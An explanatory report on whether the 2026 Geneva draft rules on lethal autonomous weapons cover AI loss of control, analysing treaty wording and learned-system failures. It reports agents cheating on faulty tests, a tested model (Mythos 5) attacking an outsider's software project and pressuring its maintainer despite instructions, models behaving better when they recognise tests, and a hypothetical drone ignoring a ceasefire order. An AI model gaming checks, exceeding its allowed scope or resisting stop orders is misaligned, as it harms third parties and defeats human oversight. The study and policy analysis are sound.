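# Can the Geneva draft rules on autonomous weapons cover loss of control of AI?

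## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the question of loss of control

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. States have debated such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and on 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE on LAWS) agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. In AI safety, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot bring it back under control. Much of the Geneva text concerns operator error and weapons that do not perform as expected. It is less clear whether the text also covers a weapon whose software has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

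### The convention and its protocols

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The restrictions are in five protocols attached to the convention, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state joins the convention by accepting at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. New law on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would most naturally take the form of a sixth protocol, and each government would have to decide whether to accept it after its adoption.

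Under Article 8(2) of the convention, the parties must hold a conference to negotiate a protocol if a majority of them, and at least 18, agree. That majority probably exists. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. But a majority can only convene the conference, not adopt a protocol, because CCW meetings adopt texts by consensus and any single party can block one by objecting.

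Some states have avoided that rule before by negotiating at conferences held elsewhere, which produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, but all three attend the LAWS talks. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, puts usual attendance at 80 to 100 governments, including all the major military powers.

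### The talks since 2014

The parties held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before setting up the expert group, which first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties endorsed a list of guiding principles in 2019, including that existing law applies fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for their use, but agreed on nothing of substance in the next two years. The group's mandates lasted one year each. Just Security explains that anything without consensus at the end of the year was dropped, so the group started again with much of its progress lost.

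In late 2023 the parties gave the group three years instead. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a single draft in 2024, the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, and the rolling text became the substantive part of its final report. The mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so delegations could agree on content without deciding whether it would go into a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. They needed that flexibility because, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law suffices. The Review Conference of November 2026 did not launch treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia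 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes this to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate".

### What consensus does to a text

Anyone interpreting the set of elements has to allow for the effect of consensus on its wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, included a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used lawfully. On 3 September 2026, the day before the last session was due to end, the chair told delegates that he had removed it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, and no other verb was acceptable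 to everyone. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but continued with the negotiations.

A state can also join a consensus and put its own interpretation on record, as Türkiye did on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that every "must" in the text restates an existing obligation and applies to each state only so far as that state is already bound. It also said that references to control and human judgement create no new standard, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair then suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that let the report keep the date of 4 September even though, according to Human Rights Watch, the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

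The 128 parties agreed on the wording, but on some points they agreed on little else. If the text does not mention a problem, nobody may have thought of it, or one delegation may have objected to the sentence that dealt with it. A broad phrase may be a deliberate catch-all or the only phrase the parties could still accept on the last night of negotiations.

### The law of targeting

Almost everything in the draft is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a party may attack. Its fullest written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, though not the United States, Israel or Türkiye. Four rules matter for the draft.

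The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. For example, a gunner may target an artillery piece but not the ambulance parked behind it.

The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It also covers weapons that cannot be directed at one, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The standard example of an indiscriminate attack is shelling a whole town because there is a barracks somewhere in it.

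Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sniper on the roof would break this rule, even though the sniper is a lawful target.

The rules on precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For example, a drone crew that sees farm workers climb out of a supposed troop truck must call off the strike.

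The rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) are for people. According to the December 2025 draft, IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The rules also depend heavily on what people know at the time. Proportionality depends on the harm expected, and precautions depend on what was feasible for the planner. So when a weapon does something that nobody wanted, a lawyer starts with what some person knew and did beforehand, while an AI safety researcher would more likely start with the software.

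### How the draft is laid out

The December 2025 draft has five parts. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that in den Bosch went through the agreed elements in essentially the same order when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting a week after the session.

| Part of the December 2025 draft | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
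| I | Characterisation | Which weapons count as LAWS |
| II | Applicable law | IHL applies to LAWS, whatever the technology |
| III | Prohibitions and human control | Bans on certain LAWS and certain uses; human judgement and control; limits on targets, duration and area; ways to deactivate a system |
| IV | Life cycle | Legal reviews, testing, training, measures against bias |
| V | Responsibility | Accountability of states and individuals; interfaces and instructions for users; investigation of incidents |

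Part III opens with prohibitions but uses the weaker "should" for the concrete measures for keeping humans in control. Part IV also uses "should" for everything beyond the legal obligations that states already have.

Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so a number is of little use without the date of the draft it comes from. The December draft restarts its numbering in every part, while the drafts of the final report number straight through, and each deletion moved the later paragraphs up. On 2 September, in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico's delegate discussed legal reviews as paragraph 39. Two days later, Türkiye's delegate cited them as paragraph 37. The provision against a system modifying its own mission parameters was item 7C of Part III in December, paragraph 37(d) on 3 September and paragraph 36(d) on 4 September.

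### What loss of control means

Loss of control has no generally accepted definition, although California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address it. The best-known reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed assessment by independent experts. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which may arise if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, also cites the report as saying that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible.

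That definition is meant for large and lasting events. A weapon can do its damage in seconds, and it can kill the wrong people without permanently escaping human authority. For a weapon, then, loss of control means that the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. This keeps both parts of the expert definition, that control is missing and that it is hard to regain, but people have far less time to regain it. A weapon could meet this description without any capacity for long-term planning.

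The *International AI Safety Report* lists loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", alongside fabricated information and flawed code. If "malfunction" is defined that broadly, any text that covers malfunctions covers loss of control by definition. Here, "malfunction" means only that a component or piece of code fails to do what its makers specified. A learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules, can go wrong even when every part is in working order.

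Military documents sometimes use "loss of control" to mean the capture of a system by an enemy or other unauthorised party, as the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems did. The remedies for this are encryption, authentication and physical security, none of which would help against a weapon that remains in its owner's possession but attacks the wrong target because of what it learned.

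### Two readings

On a broad reading, the draft's general words cover unintended behaviour whatever its cause. The December 2025 version would ban the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ban does not specify a cause, so on its face it would cover a learned preference for the wrong kind of target as well as a jammed sensor. Under the same draft, states should also ensure that those responsible for a system can adequately anticipate and control its effects, and that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That last phrase suggests the drafters had more in mind than operator error and equipment failure.

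The narrow reading starts from the law of targeting. If duties bind people, and the law judges people by what they could know, then the text covers people misusing a weapon or fielding a faulty one. The remedies fit this reading fairly well. Part V of the December draft mentions "unintended engagements", attacks on something that the users did not mean to attack, and lists measures aimed at the user to prevent them, namely understandable interfaces, instructions and training. Testing and legal review, in Part IV, are ways of finding a defective or poorly understood weapon before anyone deploys it. No provision mentions a weapon that works as built and pursues an objective its makers never chose. The Turkish statement also supports this reading, since a text that only restates existing obligations is unlikely to contain a new one about machine learning.

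The final week of negotiations seems to have narrowed the text. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, four terms that had featured in the September debate. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, which may colour its judgement that states "significantly watered down" the report. Its list of deletions is more factual, and Austria's delegate also complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute. The removal of "development" matters most for loss of control, because a learned system acquires its objectives in training, long before any commander sees it. Some general language survived. According to the chair, the agreed measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

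The two readings give the same answer for most accidents, but they differ when nobody could reasonably have known what the weapon would do. Suppose a weapon passes its tests and its legal review, and a trained crew uses it within the set limits, but it attacks something that no one chose. Under the broad reading, this use was unlawful whatever the crew believed, because its effects were never truly anticipated, while the narrow reading treats it as a tragic accident because everyone did what the law required. A provision can also cover such a case and still do nothing to prevent it, if it doesn't require anyone to look for the problem before the weapon is in use.

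## How learned systems misbehave, and how that differs from a fault or a mistake

A learned system can go wrong even when nothing is broken, because of how engineers make it. To build software that recognises tanks, they collect labelled pictures, run the software on each one, and use an algorithm to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it labels more of the pictures correctly. After many rounds they keep the version with the best score, without ever having written down what a tank looks like.

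The score is the algorithm's only guide, and two different rules can earn the same score on the training pictures, for example "has a turret and tracks" and "stands on the kind of ground where we photographed the tanks". The algorithm tends to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn, which may not be the one the engineers intended. The engineers see the answers and the score but not the rule that produced them.

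### Misleading cues and changed conditions

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground in any weather, by day or night, and researchers have worked for decades on software that identifies the vehicles in them. They usually test it on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which modern neural networks score about 99%. To find out how much of that score depends on the vehicles, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, in both training and testing, and left only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

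This proves only that the ground contains a usable cue, not that a network trained on whole pictures uses it. Shaya's results on a newer and larger collection, ATRNet-STAR, suggest that such a network does. The collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes and tested it on the three cluttered ones, and accuracy fell from 96.8% on the familiar scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. A network given only the vehicles fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. It scored eight points higher on the new scenes despite having less information, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors. But the background explains only part of the drop, because accuracy also fell sharply without it.

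More radar training did not fix the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. This network relied more on the background than one that started from ordinary photographs, scoring 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicles were blanked out. The two scored about the same on whole pictures, so the usual benchmark score does not reveal the difference.

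In war, the enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 classes of military vehicle without camouflage. When they tested it on vehicles under branches, netting or specialised camouflage, its combined score for finding and correctly naming vehicles fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, but the detector had trouble telling similar classes apart once the camouflage hid their distinguishing features. The score recovered to 69.9 when the team used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, but this method depends on engineers knowing beforehand which change to prepare for.

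A network may also give no warning when it meets something unfamiliar. In another of Shaya's experiments, the training set showed 30 vehicle types from the same downward angle as the test images, and the other ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those ten types and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had seen from the test angle. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from the test angle, so adding such images for most types made the network worse at identifying the rest. A user would see decent results on the other 30 types and have little reason to suspect a problem. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes checking, for each vehicle type the image might show, how far the image's angle is from that of the nearest training image of that type, and referring the image to a human analyst when the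 gap is large.

### Badly specified rewards

Recognisers learn from labelled examples, but systems that have to act, such as a drone that plans its own route, often learn by reinforcement. The software tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward approximates what the developers want, and the approximation can be poor. A developer who wants a drone to clear an area of rocket launchers might reward it for every hit that the simulator registers, and the drone might learn to hit the same wreck over and over. This kind of mismatch is usually called *goal misspecification*, and exploiting it to earn a good score is called *reward hacking*.

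Reward hacking also happens after training, when a system encounters a flawed check on its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was to write code to fool it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

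When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. With one extra sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Other agents had a larger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

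These rates come from programming problems with a deliberately broken test, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The rates also vary a great deal by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The weights never changed, so the same software that behaved well alone behaved badly in a group. If the drones in a swarm share data, a test of one drone may not reveal how the swarm will behave.

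### Wrong goals that looked right

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only for the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, as it had learned to do. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal that coincided with the right one only during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another early experiment, in which an agent learned to follow a red guide that visited a set of spheres in the correct order. The agent later followed a guide that visited them in the wrong order, and carried on despite signals that it was losing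 reward.

Learned systems can behave consistently even when their training has not settled what they should do. This is more worrying than erratic behaviour, which is easy to notice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to walk through mazes to an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal, and another 96 on one goal and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not settled most of these choices, yet the agents made them consistently. A simple ranking of the objects for each agent predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings that had not been used to build the ranking.

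They also found that agents retrained on a second goal kept favouring features of their first goal, even when those features had no part in the second. If this also holds for larger systems, an army that retrains a weapon for a new campaign could not assume that the earlier objective has gone. The mazes are deliberately simple and cannot show how strong the effect would be elsewhere.

Some training methods can make a system less likely to learn the wrong goal. The usual approach maximises the average reward over many practice environments, so a wrong goal that fails only in rare ones lowers the average only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with methods based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent received in an environment and the most it could have received there. Those methods concentrate practice where the gap is large, which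 is where a wrong goal would show. In simple grid worlds they were more robust than the usual approach, though they did not always find the policy that the theory recommends. They also need practice environments in which the wrong goal and the right one call for different behaviour.

### Four test cases

Four cases show how these failures differ from the ones armies already know. In each, an armed drone searches an area set by its crew and attacks vehicles that its software identifies as rocket launchers.

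**Operator error.** A crew member swaps two digits in the coordinates, so the drone searches the wrong side of a border. It correctly identifies an object there as a launcher and destroys it, but the launcher belongs to a neutral country's army.

A malfunction occurs, for example, when a drone's worn infrared sensor misreads the temperature of a drainage pipe on a farm trailer. The software receives an image of a hot launch tube, and the drone strikes the trailer.

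**Learned error.** In the training images, launchers nearly always stood at the edge of a forest, so the software learned to treat a treeline as a sign of a launcher. The crew sets the right area and the sensor delivers a sharp picture, but the drone destroys a fire engine parked beside a forest.

**Goal-directed misbehaviour.** The drone belongs to a system that plans and runs whole missions. Its developers trained the system in simulation, using a score that rises with every launcher destroyed. Halfway through a mission, the crew hears of a ceasefire and orders the system to stop. The system keeps attacking because stopping would lower its score. Nobody wanted a weapon that ignores orders, but the developers left stop orders out of the score or simulated too few to affect training much.

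| Case | Broken part | Crew's mistake | Would an identical new drone do the same? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | None | Wrong coordinates | Only if the crew repeats the mistake | Clearer interface, better crew training |
| Malfunction | Sensor | None | No | Inspection and replacement |
| Learned error | None | None | Yes, in similar surroundings | More varied training images, tests in new surroundings |
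| Goal-directed misbehaviour | None | None | Yes, whenever stopping costs points | A different score and new training |

A cue that the recogniser has learned is present in every copy of the software, whereas a worn sensor affects only one drone. An army that sends out 200 drones with the same recogniser may therefore see the same mistake 200 times in one afternoon, and replacing parts will not correct it.

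Whether the learned error is also a malfunction depends on what counts as the recogniser's specification. If the specification is simply to identify launchers, then mistaking a fire engine for one is a malfunction. But the maker of a sensor can state how far its readings may be off, and a technician can measure them. No one can write an equivalent standard for "looks like a launcher", which is why the developers used examples. A contract can demand a certain accuracy on a set of test images, and the recogniser may well have achieved it. The last two cases could both be called developers' mistakes, because people chose the images and the score. That affects who should answer for the deaths, but the crew still had nothing broken to find and no error of their own to correct.

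The goal-directed case is a full loss of control, because the crew's order to stop has no effect. The malfunction and the learned error are losses of control only if the strike comes too fast for anyone to call it off. Operator error is not one, because the drone did what the crew told it to do.

### An AI agent that attacked outsiders

Something similar to the invented ceasefire example has happened in computer security. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it notes that the public does not get such models in this configuration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the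 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in simulation. A model can't process the full record of a long task at once, so it works from a written summary of its progress. The team edited this summary to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although by then it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm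 a real person. When the team added a section telling it in capital letters not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That last figure is the most relevant to a stop order. The instruction failed in 3 of the 25 samples. It appeared in a summary, where it may carry less weight than a direct order from a user, but a stop order that failed that often would be a serious defect in a weapon.

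To see whether the incident was a fluke, the team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two never did. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, and good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence of how a model behaves outside one.

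Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the models too strongly for finishing the task, which would be the same pressure as in the ceasefire example. They call their evidence indirect because they had little information about how the developers trained the models.

### The software in fielded weapons

Some of the software in today's weapons involves no learning. Tomahawk cruise missiles have compared camera images of the ground with stored ones since the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Russia now uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to a target automatically and continue towards it after losing contact with the operator. Ukrainian intelligence also reports that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can search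 for and choose targets themselves.

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone that may have used AI to select its target hit a wall while heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI selects the final target in such drones. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running AI on board a machine, with readable object-recognition code. None of this shows that the software misbehaved. The petrol station may have been the kind of target its makers wanted, and the crash may have been due to poor flying.

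The learned component in these accounts is a recogniser, so the radar and camouflage experiments, which use the same general kind of network for the same kind of job, carry over fairly directly. A weapon's recogniser could also learn to rely on a treeline as a false cue. The experiments' error rates carry over less well. Stein and colleagues had 360 training photographs, whereas Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. More varied data should weaken many false cues. But all of that footage comes from one war, and Shaya's test with new scenes gives reason to expect trouble when an army uses such a recogniser in a different landscape.

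The results on general-purpose models apply less directly to current weapons. Mythos 5 and Vaid's agents read instructions, write code and work through multi-step tasks. A recogniser only labels what is in a picture, and has no mission to continue when someone orders a halt. None of the accounts of fielded drones describes one controlled by a general-purpose model or trained on a mission score. Learned error is already a danger, but the evidence for goal-directed misbehaviour so far comes from toy mazes and from models doing programming and hacking tasks.

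Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports a warning from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Software that makes such decisions needs a way to rank plans, and an obvious one is to score them by the number of targets destroyed.

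## Which systems and which actions the draft covers

The bans and safeguards in the set of elements apply only to LAWS, so they do not bind a state using a system outside the characterisation, however badly the system's software behaves. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS characterised a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Paragraph 25 of the final report keeps this structure. The drone in the four test cases easily fits the characterisation, since the crew sets only an area and the software finds and attacks the launchers. Small changes to the cases, such as having the crew pick the target or using software with no weapon attached, change whether the system fits.

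### How the wording changed

The parts of a LAWS can be in separate machines. According to the United Nations transcript, on 31 August 2026 the chair replaced "functionally integrated", which some delegations found unclear, with components "that operate together". Brazil accepted the change because the new wording still covers systems that are not in a single place. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it covers components in separate units. For example, a radar on a truck, recognition software on a distant server and a launcher on a hill could together be one LAWS.

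The system must also perform all three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces how the drafts changed this wording. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in identification, selection "or" engagement. A draft of August 2024 joined the three verbs with "and" but also included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". The November revision dropped that addition. The May 2025 version left out "identify", on the theory that selecting a target includes identifying it, and the December version restored the word. Software that finds and ranks targets but cannot attack them is therefore outside the characterisation, although the August 2024 wording might have covered it.

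The group never defined "identify". Sari finds five meanings in the record, from detecting an object to classifying it in law as a military objective. In September 2025 delegates discussed a definition under which a system matches what it senses against a "pre-determined target profile", but the December draft left it out. The omission helps the draft cover learned systems. Nobody writes a target profile for a recognition system trained on images, so under that definition a state might have argued that its software did not "identify" anything.

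| Element | December 2025 | June 2026 | 31 August to 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "functionally integrated" | "functionally integrated" | "operate together" |
| Test | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Human choices that leave a system inside | Setting the parameters of the targets | Determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics | Determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics |
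| Human choices that take a system outside | None stated | Determining the specific target or group of targets | Determining the specific target or specific group of targets |

The most contested addition was "with lethal force", which the chair proposed on 31 August because some states would not accept the paragraph without it. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the characterisation if it took off a civilian's leg without killing anyone. The chair replied that it would not, because under subparagraph (b) a LAWS remains a LAWS even when someone uses it in a way that only injures people or damages objects. Switzerland suggested "with force" instead. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". This suggests that the draft kept some reference to force, and that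 whether it covers a system depends on the force the system could use.

### Capability instead of purpose

India and China wanted the characterisation to depend on what a system is designed to do. India suggested replacing "can" with "designed to", and China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China worried that equipment for marking or illuminating targets might kill someone in extreme circumstances and so count as a LAWS. The chair replied that armies had found the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun to be a very effective anti-tank weapon, and that a designer's intentions are not always clear.

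Before the group adopted paragraph 25, he read the group's understanding of it into the record. He said that the characterisation does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind and not adopted them. He added, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The statement is not part of the paragraph, but it is evidence of what the group meant. Türkiye spoke next and did not contest the statement, but recorded that it regards the characterisation as purely descriptive.

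A design test would have fit loss of control poorly, because misbehaviour is by definition something designers do not intend. The Chinese wording would also have put all four test cases in doubt. For example, the makers of a drone that hunts rocket launchers could say they designed it to destroy vehicles and that any deaths were incidental.

### A weapon that stops asking for approval

Suppose an armed drone is meant to get its crew's approval before every strike, but its software learns to attack without it. Whether the drone is a LAWS depends on what enforces the approval requirement. If the trigger circuit stays open until a crew member turns a key, the software cannot attack alone, and the drone is outside the characterisation, at least while the circuit works. If approval is only a message that the software has learned to wait for, the drone already has everything it needs to attack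 alone. On the chair's understanding, it was a LAWS from the day it entered service, even if its manual requires approval.

There are two objections to this reading. First, the 88-millimetre gun was a weapon that people found a new use for, so it doesn't settle whether "capable" includes behaviour that nobody has discovered yet. Second, the reading would also cover many drones whose crews approve every strike, if the drones carry a recogniser and an electronic trigger with only software between them. Some governments classify such weapons differently. The Pentagon's directive, which Sari quotes, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone could be semi-autonomous under the directive but a LAWS under the Geneva text.

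The wording still supports including it, because "is capable of" describes what a system can do, and the group rejected the alternatives based on intention. Pakistan made a similar point about lethal force, arguing that under a test based on results, nobody could classify a system until it had fired.

But a state can apply safeguards only to a capability it knows about. An army that trusts the approval step will classify the drone as remotely controlled and may skip the measures meant for LAWS. The first unapproved strike would show that the classification was wrong, but by then it would be too late for the measures to prevent that strike. A cautious army could avoid this by treating every armed system as a LAWS unless something outside the learned software blocks the trigger, but the chair's statement doesn't require that.

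### A chosen group or a class of targets

Since June 2026 the characterisation of LAWS has excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Delegations had warned that the December wording might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies already use lawfully. Sari gives the example of an anti-radiation missile that a crew fires at one particular air-defence radar. The missile's sensor improves its aim but does not choose between targets. The Israeli Harpy does choose its targets, circling over an area and attacking any radar whose signal matches one in its library.

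Many delegations feared that "group of targets" would become a loophole. Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had chosen each one. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but explained on 4 September that it means a group the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class within which the system decides what to attack does not qualify. A drone sent to attack six launchers that personnel photographed at a crossroads therefore falls outside the characterisation, while one sent to attack whichever launchers it finds in a valley falls within it.

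However, the photograph goes out of date. If the six launchers scatter overnight among other vehicles, the drone has to work out which ones belonged to the group, which seems hard to distinguish from selecting targets. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. To meet this concern, the chair proposed on 31 August that personnel should have to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the targets. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text, but Türkiye objected that it would classify loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons as LAWS. Singapore added that nobody launching a torpedo at a moving ship can know the exact moment of impact. Britain and Brazil preferred the wording "circumstances", and the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". The chair did not mention timing in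 his statement on 4 September.

The exception also puts some learned errors outside the draft. A crew might lock a missile on to one launcher, but the missile loses it in smoke and its learned recogniser then fixes on a fire engine. The recogniser could be the same one as in the test case, with the same false cue, but because people determined the specific target, the missile appears to be outside the characterisation. The exception concerns what the personnel determine when they attack, not what the weapon does afterwards, so it is a weak objection that nobody determined the target the missile actually hit. A stronger objection is that a missile able to find a new target is capable of selecting one, since the chair wanted the whole characterisation to depend on capability. But the exception depends on how people use a weapon on a given day, so the same missile could be a LAWS in one attack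 and not in the next.

### What stays outside

The largest exclusion is software that advises people. Australia said on 31 August that the text does not aim to cover decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS. Sari's distinction is that a decision-support system informs a decision to use violence, while a LAWS carries it out. If a program lists 200 suspected launchers and an officer approves each strike after a few seconds, the draft does not cover the program, even if it relies on treelines to identify the launchers. The officer must still do everything feasible to verify the targets. The draft's measure against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, applies only to LAWS, although an officer approving a long list clearly could need it too.

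Cyber agents mostly fall outside the draft too. A LAWS must include a weapon, and the CCW deals with conventional weapons. Brazil proposed the words "with physical force" partly to exclude systems that armies use in war without physical effects. The August debate offers little support for treating malicious code that opens a dam's gates as a LAWS, though a state might argue that such code is a weapon. Paragraph 25 would not have covered Mythos 5's attack on an outsider's software project in July 2026, even if a military unit had been running the system.

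Logistics software is even further from being covered, because it does not engage targets. Whether the draft covers command software depends on who or what receives its orders. If soldiers receive them, the software is not covered, because the soldiers intervene between it and the attack. If armed drones receive them and obey automatically, the software and the drones operate together and can be a single LAWS.

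The draft's main rules do not cover some harm even when the weapon is plainly a LAWS. The CCW applies in armed conflict and occupation, and the chair told the preparatory meeting in September that the characterisation is set "within the framework of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript. If a drone strikes its own side's spectators at an exercise, the draft's provisions on testing were relevant beforehand, but the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate concerns attacks, which in IHL means violence against an adversary. The duty to investigate, in the December version, covers incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and a training accident may involve none. A drone that hits a power line on the way to its search area and blacks out a hospital has not carried out an attack in this sense either.

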